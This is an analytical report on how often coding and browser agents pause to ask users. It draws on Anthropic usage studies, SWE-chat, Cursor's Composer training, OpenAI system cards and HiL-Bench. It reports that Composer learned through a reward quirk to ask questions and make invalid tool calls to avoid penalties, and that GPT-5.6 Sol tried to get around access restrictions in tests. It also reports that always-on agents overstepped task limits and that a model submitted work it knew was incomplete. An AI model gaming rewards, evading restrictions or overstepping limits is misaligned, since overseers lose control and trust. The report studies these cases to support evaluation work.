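Auto mode can add scrutiny for developers who already have broad allow-rules. Claude Code sets aside rules that would let Claude run any shell command or Python script, and the reviewer checks those commands, which previously ran unchecked. The user sees no more prompts than before. Switching to auto mode would also add a reviewer to the 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode, where almost nothing required approval.

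Users can also keep manual approval for only the actions where their judgment matters most. In auto mode, an ask-rule can require a prompt before Claude publishes code to a shared project, while routine commands go to the reviewer. A user can instead tell Claude to wait before deploying, and the reviewer will block deployment until the user lifts the restriction, but the instruction can be lost if the software later shortens the conversation. An ask-rule is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the conversation history. If prompts become less effective as they accumulate, developers who see fewer of them may be more likely to read each one.

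## Changes over time and across model releases

Coding agents improved a great deal in 2025 and 2026, but the main published data series don't clearly show a new model changing how often they pause. The length of Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in about three months, while the typical turn stayed the same. Anthropic's employees stepped in less often, but their mix of tasks also changed. In SWE-chat, the rates of questions and interruptions stayed roughly the same from January to September 2026. The clearest case of a model learning to ask more is at Cursor, where a flaw in the training reward caused the change.

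### The longest turns

Anthropic's February study also tracked how long Claude Code turns lasted, focusing mainly on the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds. That length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable, so the growth was mostly confined to roughly the longest 1% of turns.

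During a 45-minute turn, Claude works without asking anything, but this doesn't show that it has become less likely to ask, because bigger jobs also produce longer turns. Suppose one turn in 500 is a large job, half of the large jobs run past 25 minutes, a quarter run past 45, and all other turns are short. One turn in 1,000 then lasts more than 25 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes. If large jobs become twice as common, one turn in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes and the percentile rises to 45, although Claude handles each job as before.

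Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases. If better models were the only cause, it should have jumped at each launch. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, while the product also improved. The smooth increase is good evidence against a model that suddenly stopped asking questions, but weaker evidence against a gradual effect of new models, since people need time to switch and to learn what they can hand over.

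The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic explains this by saying that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. In the invented example, if newcomers doubled the number of turns but brought no large jobs, the percentile would fall back to 25 minutes. Elsewhere in the study, Anthropic reports that the actual percentile was about 42 minutes, so either newcomers accounted for far fewer turns than existing users or they brought some large jobs.

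According to the newsletter Latent Space, the same chart shows a rebound when Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model. That would be the closest thing to a release effect in the series. But the study came out on February 18, about a month after the decline began, so any rebound was short, and the user base was growing quickly at the time.

A turn's length in minutes also depends on how fast the model runs. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating output, Fast Mode would finish it in 18 minutes, with as many points at which Claude could have stopped to ask. Subagents, which work on parts of a task in parallel, also shorten turns. Turn length could therefore fall while the number of actions between pauses stayed the same or rose.

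SWE-chat does not settle whether the longest turns kept growing. Baumann and colleagues found that the median turn length was relatively stable through September 2026, while the longest turns fluctuated. The 99.9th percentile over the whole period was 55 minutes. But with roughly 158,000 Claude Code prompts over about eight months, only four or five turns exceed that percentile in an average week, so a few unusually long jobs could change the measured trend a lot.

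### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Anthropic has also published two comparisons of how its employees use Claude Code. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) analyzed 200,000 internal transcripts from February and August 2025. The February 2026 study compared August with December.

| Inside Anthropic | Period in 2025 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human turns per transcript | February to August | 6.2 | 4.1 |
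| Longest run of tool calls in a transcript | February to August | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Task complexity, on a scale of 1 to 5 | February to August | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Human interventions per session | August to December | 5.4 | 3.3 |

The two comparisons must measure different things, so they can't be joined into one decline from 6.2 to 3.3. In August, the average transcript had 4.1 human turns, including the opening request, so about 3.1 came later. But the average session that month had 5.4 interventions. Either interventions include input other than messages, such as answers to permission prompts, or the two studies covered different sessions.

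The number of human turns fell by a third while average task complexity rose. Harder work should have increased the number, because on complex tasks Claude tends to ask more questions and users interrupt more. Something else must have changed, whether the model, the product, or how employees wrote instructions and divided up their work.

Some of the drop could reflect how employees divided their work rather than how often Claude paused. Two tasks of three turns each produce one six-turn transcript if a developer gives them to Claude in the same session, but two three-turn transcripts if the developer starts a new session for the second task. The kinds of tasks also changed. New features went from 14.3% to 36.9% of internal Claude Code use, and design or planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. Anthropic says this may mean that Claude had become better at such work, but it could also reflect changes in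 how teams used the tool.

Anthropic says Claude handles around 20 actions before needing human input, up from about 10. But these figures are averages of the longest run of tool calls in each transcript, so a typical run was shorter. A run can also end because the task is finished.

Run length also varies with how much the user leaves to Claude. In Anthropic's June 2026 study, Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when the user made more than 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do. Employees who began delegating more of the planning could therefore have roughly doubled the length of Claude's runs without a new model.

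Interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session while Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were granting more autonomy and getting better results. A fall in interventions alone could also mean that people had stopped checking, so the higher success rate is encouraging if both figures cover the same kind of work. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the intervention average is limited to those tasks. It also doesn't separate answers to Claude's questions from interruptions and corrections, so we can't tell whether Claude asked less, people corrected it less, or both.

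Employees continued to supervise Claude even though they had fewer exchanges with it. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude. Engineers described checking its output, especially when the work was complex or the stakes were high. Much of that checking happens outside the session, so a count of human turns would not include it.

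### Agents that wait for people

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. It calls human attention the bottleneck for agent output. Even non-technical employees would need half the work week to read everything their agents wrote.

Several accounts of the study give a figure of 80% for waiting, but they differ on what it measures. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, writes that an agent spends 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person to answer. A Korean-language summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), also gives about 80% of session time. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes it as the share of session delays caused by waiting for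 human input. If delays took up a tenth of a session, for example, the Fortune version would mean that the agent waited for a person only 8% of the time.

The study's 80% figure probably means the share of a session spent waiting for people, rather than the share of delays caused by waiting. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also understood the study to show that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which follows from the first reading but not the second.

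Even so, 80% idle time is weak evidence of how often agents stop. In an hour-long session with 48 minutes of waiting, the agent could have stopped twice for 24 minutes each or 24 times for two minutes each. An agent also waits after it finishes a task, so not all of the waiting is for answers to questions.

Agents' idle time rises when people open more sessions, even if every agent behaves as before. If each turn takes an agent three minutes and then needs two minutes of a person's attention, someone with one session completes 12 turns an hour, and the agent is idle for 24 minutes, or 40% of the time. With ten sessions, the person can handle only 30 turns an hour, or three per agent. Each agent then works for nine minutes an hour and is idle 85% of the time, although the share of turns that end in a pause is the same.

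How a study treats long gaps also matters. Baumann and colleagues exclude idle periods longer than two minutes when they measure the length of SWE-chat sessions. In the example with ten sessions, where each agent waits 17 minutes between turns, that rule would remove all of the waiting.

Hochstein observes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may be no problem if the person is doing something more valuable. But when one person supervises many agents, each question delays the others, so a question worth asking someone who is watching a single agent may not be worth asking in a queue of ten.

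### Steady rates in SWE-chat

SWE-chat is the best check on these trends from outside Anthropic. Baumann and colleagues plotted seven-day averages of Claude Code's questions, users' interruptions and users' pushback from January to September 2026, and describe all three as "relatively stable". This stability is notable because vibe coding sessions, in which the agent writes nearly all of the saved code, rose from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months.

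That change could not have changed the interruption rate much, because the rates for the three modes all lie between 3.5% and 5.2%. Even if vibe coding had been at one end of that range and the other two modes at the other end, moving 30% of turns into vibe coding would have changed the overall rate by only about half a percentage point.

The stable lines also suggest that the overall question rate rose from 1.4% in SWE-chat's first release to 3.4% in the second mainly because the analysis included different turns. If Claude had begun to ask more than twice as often, the second release's own timeline should show a clear rise, and it doesn't. Comparing only the two overall rates could therefore give the false impression that a new model asked many more questions.

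A smaller effect could easily have gone undetected. At an average of about 4,500 Claude Code turns a week, a true question rate of 3.4% would produce about 150 turns with a question. By chance alone, the weekly rate would usually fall between about 2.9% and 3.9%. It would actually vary more, because a few heavy users supply many of the turns. The early weeks are probably noisier still, since Entire did not launch its recording tool publicly until February 10.

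The timeline probably leaves out plain-text questions, so its figures would also fall if a new model switched from the question tool to asking in plain text. The data end on September 4, three weeks after auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers, so they provide little evidence about the effect of that change.

### Changes in who uses the agent and for what

A stable average can hide a change in behavior, and an average can also move when nobody's behavior has changed. Anthropic's interruption rates make this easy to see. New users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. If each group accounts for half of all turns, the overall rate is 7%. If newcomers then join and the experienced users' share falls to 30%, the overall rate becomes 6.2%:

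0.5 × 9% + 0.5 × 5% = 7.0%

0.3 × 9% + 0.7 × 5% = 6.2%

The rate has fallen by more than a tenth, although the agent and each user's behavior are unchanged. A company that released a new model in the same month might report that people needed to interrupt it less. The shift could also hide a decline in quality. If both groups interrupted 13% more often because the new model was worse, the overall rate would return to 7% and the release would appear to have had no effect.

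Changes in the mix of tasks can push rates in the other direction. In Anthropic's June study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic does not give question rates for these kinds of work. If, hypothetically, Claude asked questions in 3% of turns when fixing code and 7% of turns on everything else, and sessions were equally long, the change in tasks would raise the overall question rate from 5.7% to 6.2%.

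The June study also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. This value rose by 27% on average over the seven months, apparently because people were giving Claude more substantial work. Claude asks more often on complex tasks, so this change could also raise the question rate, even within a single kind of work. The study reports averages of about four turns per session and about ten actions per prompt, but these cover the whole seven months, so they can't show whether Claude was going longer between pauses by the end.

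Analysts can remove part of the problem by calculating the rate separately for each group and combining the groups in fixed proportions. In the example with new and experienced users, weighting each group at one half in both months would give 7% both times, correctly showing no change. But this works only for differences analysts have recorded. People who switch to a new model in its first week may be more adventurous than those who wait, in ways that session counts and task labels don't capture.

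A better method is to give two versions to similar users at the same time, as Cursor does in A/B tests of its Composer model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that an improved version of Composer 1.5 reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often. Because both versions were in use at once, growth in the number of new users would not explain the difference.

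Cursor's listed results do not include questions or interruptions, so they do not show whether the new version paused more or less. They do suggest how small an update's effect can be. If an update cut interruptions by 3%, an overall rate of 7% would fall to about 6.8%. In the example above, the change of users moved the rate four times as far.

### When Composer learned to ask

Cursor's article also describes how training made a model ask more questions for a bad reason. The company trains Composer partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a high score, called the reward. Much of this training usually takes place in simulated coding environments, but Cursor also uses live sessions because a computer is much easier to simulate than its user.

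In this live training, Cursor deploys a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from its sessions. It turns users' reactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust the model. If the new version passes tests, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again. Each cycle takes about five hours, so a behavior that earns a high reward can spread quickly.

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. At one point, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of what Jackson and colleagues call a "quirk" in the reward, asking more questions never became a disadvantage. Editing declined, and by their account it would have fallen precipitously without intervention. Cursor noticed this through monitoring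 and changed the reward, which stabilized the behavior.

Cursor does not publish the formula, but a simple hypothetical reward shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's score is the share of its edits that users keep, and it receives 100 requests. Users keep 95% of its edits on the 80 easy requests and half on the 20 risky ones. If the model edits in every case, users keep 86 of the 100 edits. If it asks a question on the 20 risky requests and makes no edit, users keep 76 of 80, and its score rises from 86% to 95%. It could keep raising its score by also avoiding the riskiest of the remaining 80 requests.

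This would look like progress in the logs, because the question rate would rise from zero to 20% and users would reject a smaller share of the edits. The questions would also come at sensible times, since the model would ask about the work it was most likely to get wrong. The Composer case suggests that a model can be calibrated in the way Anthropic sees in Claude and still use its questions to avoid work.

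Some of Composer's questions may well have been useful, since the user's intention is often unclear when an edit is risky, and an answer could have made the edit safer. Jackson and colleagues do not report how far the question rate rose, or how often an answer led to a better edit. They describe the problem as a reward that favored asking a question whether or not the answer would help.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained such calls, so the model made them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Clarifying questions are harder to judge than invalid calls, because a careful agent would also ask them.

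Later turns can help distinguish useful questions from work avoidance. If a question was useful, the user's answer should usually lead to an edit in the next turn or two, and the share of requests that end in finished work should hold steady or rise. If the model is avoiding work, that share should fall as questions increase. In Composer's case, the warning sign was a falling edit rate, which a count of questions alone would not have revealed.

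Cursor argues that live training makes this sort of exploit easier to catch, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users complain when their work isn't done. The argument has some merit, but it is weaker when the exploit involves asking questions. A user may answer a polite question instead of complaining, and the company would then see the problem only if it also tracked edits.

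A reward can also lead a model to ask fewer questions. If it gives credit only for finished work, the model may learn to guess where it should have asked. The drop in questions would look like growing competence until users started correcting the wrong guesses. A change in the question rate after a release is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the developer rewarded, and developers seldom publish that in detail.

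Cursor can release several versions of Composer in a day, so the model's behavior may change without a new model name. A comparison of "Composer 1.5" with its successor would average over many versions of each, possibly including some that had learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

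## Computer-use and browser agents

Agents that operate a browser or a desktop pause for reasons that rarely come up in coding, such as a login page or a purchase that needs confirmation. The main figures on these pauses come from OpenAI's tests and a study of 20 paid participants, so they don't show how often such agents pause in everyday use. In the tests, recent models asked for confirmation before at least 98% of payments. In the study, the participants did roughly one step in six themselves.

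One reason for the thin evidence may be that fewer people use these agents. Anthropic released a test version of computer use in 2024, but Fortune (2026) still described the concept as outside the mainstream in September 2026. Anthropic's sample of API calls includes agents outside software engineering, but Anthropic measured human involvement rather than how often the agents paused.

### Confirmations, takeovers and approvals

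OpenAI launched its browser agent, Operator, in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the agent's safeguards. OpenAI (2025) trained a later version on examples of when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, asks before it completes a purchase, sends an email or otherwise changes something in the outside world.

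These confirmations fall between permission prompts and clarifying questions. A written policy defines when the agent must request confirmation, but the model has to recognize that the policy applies, so it can fail to request confirmation when it should.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), developers who build on the model can supply their own confirmation policy, so the same model might pause before submitting any form in one product and only before payments in another.

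ChatGPT agent launched with another kind of pause, called Watch Mode. When the agent was working somewhere sensitive, such as a logged-in bank account, Watch Mode paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Such a pause involves no question from the agent and no objection from the user, so counting it as a question or interruption would be misleading.

Login pages can require a handover, in which the user takes control of the browser, types a password and lets the agent continue. But an agent may look for a way around a barrier instead of stopping. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces, starting each run just after the agent had met a restriction, such as an "access denied" error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in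 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the test left out the released products' safeguards. Even so, the results show that an agent can have a low pause rate because it keeps going when it should stop.

Some products also require approval for each new website or application. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation in May 2026, if the user had turned on automatic review, requests to visit a new website went to the automatic reviewer, but requests to operate a desktop application still went to the user. Moving a task from the browser to a desktop program could therefore add human pauses, even with the same model and autonomy setting.

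Other browser agents seek less approval by design. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that Perplexity's browser, Comet, proceeds on its own once the user starts a task, unlike ChatGPT agent, which has approval steps. The index found no published safety tests of Comet as an agent, so there is no confirmation score to compare with OpenAI's.

### How often models confirm in tests

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports "confirmation recall", the share of relevant actions for which the agent correctly asked the user before acting. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0%, and two versions of Operator scored 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI notes that the 91.0% figure understates ChatGPT agent's recall, because many of the apparent failures were scoring mistakes. For critical actions, ChatGPT agent scored 100.0% on payments and on changes to sharing permissions, and 99.9% on high-stakes messages.

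A year later the results were similar. The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, gives scores for seven models from several generations. The scores range from 98% to 100% for payments and for high-stakes messages, and from 91% to 94% for general confirmations. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest flagship of the seven, scored 98% for payments, 99% for high-stakes messages and 93% for general confirmations.

Even a small miss rate can matter when the action is a payment. If an agent asked for confirmation 98% of the time in testing, and the test matched ordinary use, it would be expected to make one in 50 purchases without asking. The test may not match ordinary use, because developers often choose test cases that are harder than typical requests.

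These scores also don't count unnecessary confirmations, so an agent that asked before every action would score 100%. OpenAI gives no separate rate for unnecessary confirmations.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI measured what went wrong rather than whether the model asked the user for input. It gave models browser and computer tasks in realistic workplace applications, such as email, project management and sales software. The tasks were adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without the default confirmation policy.

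| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Disclosure of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

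Some categories have higher rates than the total, presumably because each covers only the tasks where that outcome was a risk.

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate by more than half and its unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. This is good evidence that telling a model when to ask can prevent harm. The policy made little difference overall for GPT-6 Astra, and the table has no margins of error, so the small changes could be chance. Astra still did better without the policy than Sol did with it.

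Astra may have learned in training when to pause, or it may have found the safe route without pausing. The test results don't show which, because OpenAI doesn't report how often either model asked for confirmation. A model that makes fewer mistakes may need fewer confirmations, so a falling confirmation rate isn't necessarily a bad sign.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results also varied greatly with the choice of test. It confirmed 98% of payments in the July test but made unauthorized transactions in 7.4% of the relevant September tests, even with a confirmation policy in place. This is probably because the September tasks made it harder to see that an action needed approval. For instance, the user might have approved one order, and the agent might have assumed that this covered a second. A high score on obvious purchases is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle such cases.

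In its developer guidance, OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. It warns that the model may therefore stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. The guidance includes no rate and isn't specific to computer use. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, so the September results no longer describe the company's newest models.

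#### Agents that work while the user is away

In late September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and can follow up on work by email, text message or Slack without a new request. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and revised it after early testing found weaknesses in how they handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. The revision mitigated the problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

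An agent that runs for days also has to detect when an earlier approval no longer applies. In one test, OpenAI changed the agent's permissions or the scope of its task partway through. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission change was explicit.

In another test, dots worked through a series of tasks whose limits often changed without the user saying so. OpenAI found moderate overreach in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve, but no severe breaches. If the risk per task had stayed the same, the twelve-task rate would have been about 14%. The higher rate suggests that limits may become harder to track as work accumulates, although it could also be due to chance.

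### Recordings of people working with web agents

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents CowCorpus, a dataset that records when people stepped in while an agent used the web. Twenty participants each completed 20 tasks, for 400 recordings. Ten of the tasks, such as finding nutritionist jobs in Ohio, were the same for everyone, and the participants chose the other ten.

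The study used CowPilot, a browser extension that highlights each action the agent proposes. The user can let the agent continue, pause it or take over. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models.

| Average per task | Agent steps | Human steps | Agent time | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 7.1 | 1.6 | 93 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Tasks participants chose | 6.1 | 0.9 | 72 seconds | 14 seconds |

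These averages imply that people carried out about 500 of 3,140 steps, or 16%, but elsewhere the paper gives 1,476 human steps out of 4,224, or 35%. The lower figure is more plausible because users intervened at about 15% of steps in the data reserved for testing predictions, even though that data excluded participants who never intervened.

Counting the steps that users perform overstates how often they intervene, because a user who takes over and makes three clicks has intervened only once. If a typical takeover lasted three steps, there would be about one takeover for every two standard tasks. A CowCorpus task is roughly comparable to one turn in Claude Code, where people interrupt between 5% and 9% of turns, so the rate in CowCorpus would still be far higher.

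The weak model and the study design probably each explain part of the difference. CowPilot invites users to check every action, and the participants knew they were there to work with an agent. Participants could also attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the recordings may leave out some of the worst runs.

#### Why people stepped in

Participants often stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was repeating itself. They also took over when it encountered drop-down menus, captchas or page layouts that changed. Asking the user a question would rarely have helped with the wrong clicks, but the agent did need the user to solve captchas.

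Participants also intervened when they had left out a preference. Some, for example, asked the agent to buy toothpaste and named a brand only after seeing what the agent was doing. A question about the brand could have helped. In other cases the agent ignored a requirement the user had already stated, such as a price limit, and asking again would have added nothing. Guo and colleagues don't report how common each reason was, so we can't tell from CowCorpus what share of takeovers a question would have prevented.

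Participants also differed a lot. The study sorted them into four groups by how often and how late they intervened, and by whether they gave control back to the agent. One group never intervened. Another intervened rarely and late, then usually finished the task without the agent. With only 20 people, the exact groups are uncertain, but a few more participants from either of these groups could change the average considerably.

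#### Predicting when to ask

Guo and colleagues then tested whether a model could predict when a user would step in, so that the agent could ask at that point. The test set had 251 steps with 37 interventions. Based on the published scores, GPT-4o correctly predicted 8 of the 37 and raised 36 false alarms. After training on CowCorpus, the smaller Gemma 27B also predicted 8, but raised only 8 false alarms.

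Training raised Gemma's accuracy by 61 percentage points, from 24% to 85%, which the paper describes as an improvement of over 61%. The gain was so large largely because the untrained version predicted an intervention at most steps. A system that never asked would also have scored 85%. Unlike that system, the trained model found some of the useful moments to ask, but it missed 29 of the 37.

The researchers built another trained model into a new version of the agent, PlowPilot, which asked for input only when it predicted an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated CowPilot. Users gave CowPilot 4.05 out of 7 and PlowPilot 5.25 when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone. However, 12 of the 16 had never used CowPilot, so the comparison is partly between different people. The study also doesn't show whether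 PlowPilot's users missed more of the agent's mistakes.

#### Studies of Magentic-UI

Microsoft's Magentic-UI is a research system in which the user and agent agree on a plan, share the work and rely on "action guards", which hold certain actions for approval. In the *Magentic-UI* (2025) study, participants supervised three tasks at once, chosen because they needed checking and were likely to trigger these features. Several participants said the agent's slowness would bother them less if they could do other things while action guards protected them.

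*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied 12 employees of a large technology company using Magentic-UI in one-hour sessions. Its three tasks sometimes caused errors and often triggered requests for human involvement, again by design. Both studies can show how people respond when an agent stops, but a pause rate from either would mostly reflect the researchers' choice of tasks.

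### Why coding rates may not carry over

A browser agent's mistakes are harder to correct than a coding agent's, because an email cannot be unsent once someone has read it and a payment may be hard to recover. Some CowCorpus participants took over early for this reason, especially on tasks where the agent had already failed. An agent that guesses and waits for corrections may be a poor choice for an online shop, even if it is acceptable in a code editor.

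Mistakes can also be harder to see. One of the standard CowCorpus tasks was to find the cheapest property in London with bike storage and a gym. The user can't run a test to confirm the answer, and checking it properly means repeating much of the search. Users may therefore miss more of a browser agent's mistakes, and so correct it less often than a coding agent that makes the same number.

The users differ too. A browser agent may work for someone who knows exactly which hotel they want but nothing about how the agent operates. That person could easily answer questions about preferences, but a product that asked about security equally often would get much worse answers to those questions.

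Browser and email agents also read text written by strangers, including instructions meant to hijack them. OpenAI sent dots 50,000 simulated emails, about a third of them attacks, and recorded no successful attack. In the runs OpenAI inspected, dots commonly held back from risky requests and notified or asked the user. How often such a product pauses depends partly on how many suspicious messages it receives, a factor with no close equivalent in most coding sessions.

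The mix of tasks could matter even more. About 58% of the tasks that CowCorpus participants chose were searches for information, and about 5% involved shopping or booking services. If one task in 20 were a purchase, an agent that asked users to confirm every purchase but never asked anything else would pause in 5% of tasks. That is close to the rates at which Claude Code asks questions in public logs, but it would depend entirely on how often people used the agent to shop.

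## Laboratory tests of asking compared with real use

A laboratory test can show whether an agent asks when it should, because the researchers decide in advance which tasks lack something the agent needs. Logs of real use show how often agents ask, but not which turns called for a question. In one demanding test of asking, the best model in the first results, from April 2026, solved about a quarter of the tasks, and the best current models solve more than three-quarters. These scores don't measure how well the models ask in real use. Agents in SWE-chat asked in about 3% of turns, which could mean that they asked nearly every time they should have or that they missed nine out of ten occasions.

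### Removing a fact from the task

To build such a test, researchers start with a programming task that has a full description and an automatic check of the finished code. They remove a necessary fact from the description and let the agent ask for it. A second language model with the full description plays the user and answers the agent's questions. The researchers then record whether the agent asked and whether its code passed the check.

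Two rates describe how well an agent decides when to ask. Let r be the chance that it asks when a question is needed, and f the chance that it asks when none is needed. A good agent has a high r and a low f. A test needs tasks with complete instructions as well as tasks with incomplete instructions, because an agent that always asked would score perfectly on the incomplete ones alone.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran an early experiment of this kind on 500 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. Human reviewers had already judged that these issues contained enough information to be solved. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each one, keeping the technical terms but dropping much of the detail. It also played the user and could answer questions only from the original issue and a list of the files that needed changes.

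The answers helped the models. When the instructions forced Claude Sonnet 4 to ask about the shortened issues, it reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues. Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own full-issue rate, partly because its questions were too general to produce much information.

The researchers then let each model choose whether to ask, giving it either a full or a shortened issue. The mildest instruction said the agent could ask if anything was unclear. A firmer one told it to check that it had all the necessary information before going on, and the strongest said asking was critical to success.

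| Asked on shortened issues (r) / on full issues (f) | Mild | Firmer | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

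When the instructions didn't mention asking, the models almost never asked. Encouragement to ask made Claude Sonnet 4 ask more often about incomplete issues and less often about complete ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 found many more of the gaps but also began asking about complete issues. Llama went from asking about half the time to nearly always, and showed no sign that it could tell complete issues from incomplete ones.

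The experiment may understate r for careful agents because it counted only questions asked in the first three steps of a run. An agent that read the code for ten steps and then asked would count as silent. But the experiment may also overstate r, because GPT-4o removed more from the issues than real users tend to leave out. Naturally vague issues contain more error messages and code snippets, so their gaps are probably harder to notice.

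### HiL-Bench and its successors

All of those models are now old, and the strongest test from 2026 is also harder. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had human annotators put three to five gaps in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. Some gaps are missing facts, and others are ambiguous or contradictory instructions. One database task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", without being told how short a quick stop is.

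Agents can discover many of the gaps only during the work. For example, an agent has to inspect the database to learn that it doesn't define "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could see only the task description, compared with 61% when it could explore. A test limited to the agent's opening message would therefore miss most of its useful questions.

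The agent asks through a tool called ask_human. Another model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the missing fact if the question targets one, or the words "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. Trinh and colleagues measure recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that target a gap. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

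Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The formula gives low scores to agents that ask indiscriminately. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores only 14.5%.

| First results | Software: gaps found | Software: questions on target | Software: tasks solved | Database: gaps found | Database: questions on target | Database: tasks solved |
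|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 23.5% | 56.5% | 2.0% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 47.5% | 5.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 9.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 39.3% |

"Solved" means that at least one of three attempts passed. When the same models had all the missing facts at the start, they solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks and 86% to 91% of the database tasks. Most of the failures therefore came from missing facts rather than from an inability to write the code.

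The solve rates still understate how well agents asked, because an agent had to close every gap in a task to pass. Software tasks averaged about 3.6 gaps. An agent with an independent 36% chance of finding each gap would find them all only about 3% of the time.

An agent can also notice that something is missing and not ask about it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classified as "alignment" failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models mostly didn't notice that anything was missing.

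Newer models do far better. In the current ranking for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. These scores appear to be the share of all 300 tasks that a model solved within three attempts. The ranking may not match the April results exactly, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% in it but averages about 24% across its two solve rates in the table, though this difference is much smaller than the improvement in newer models.

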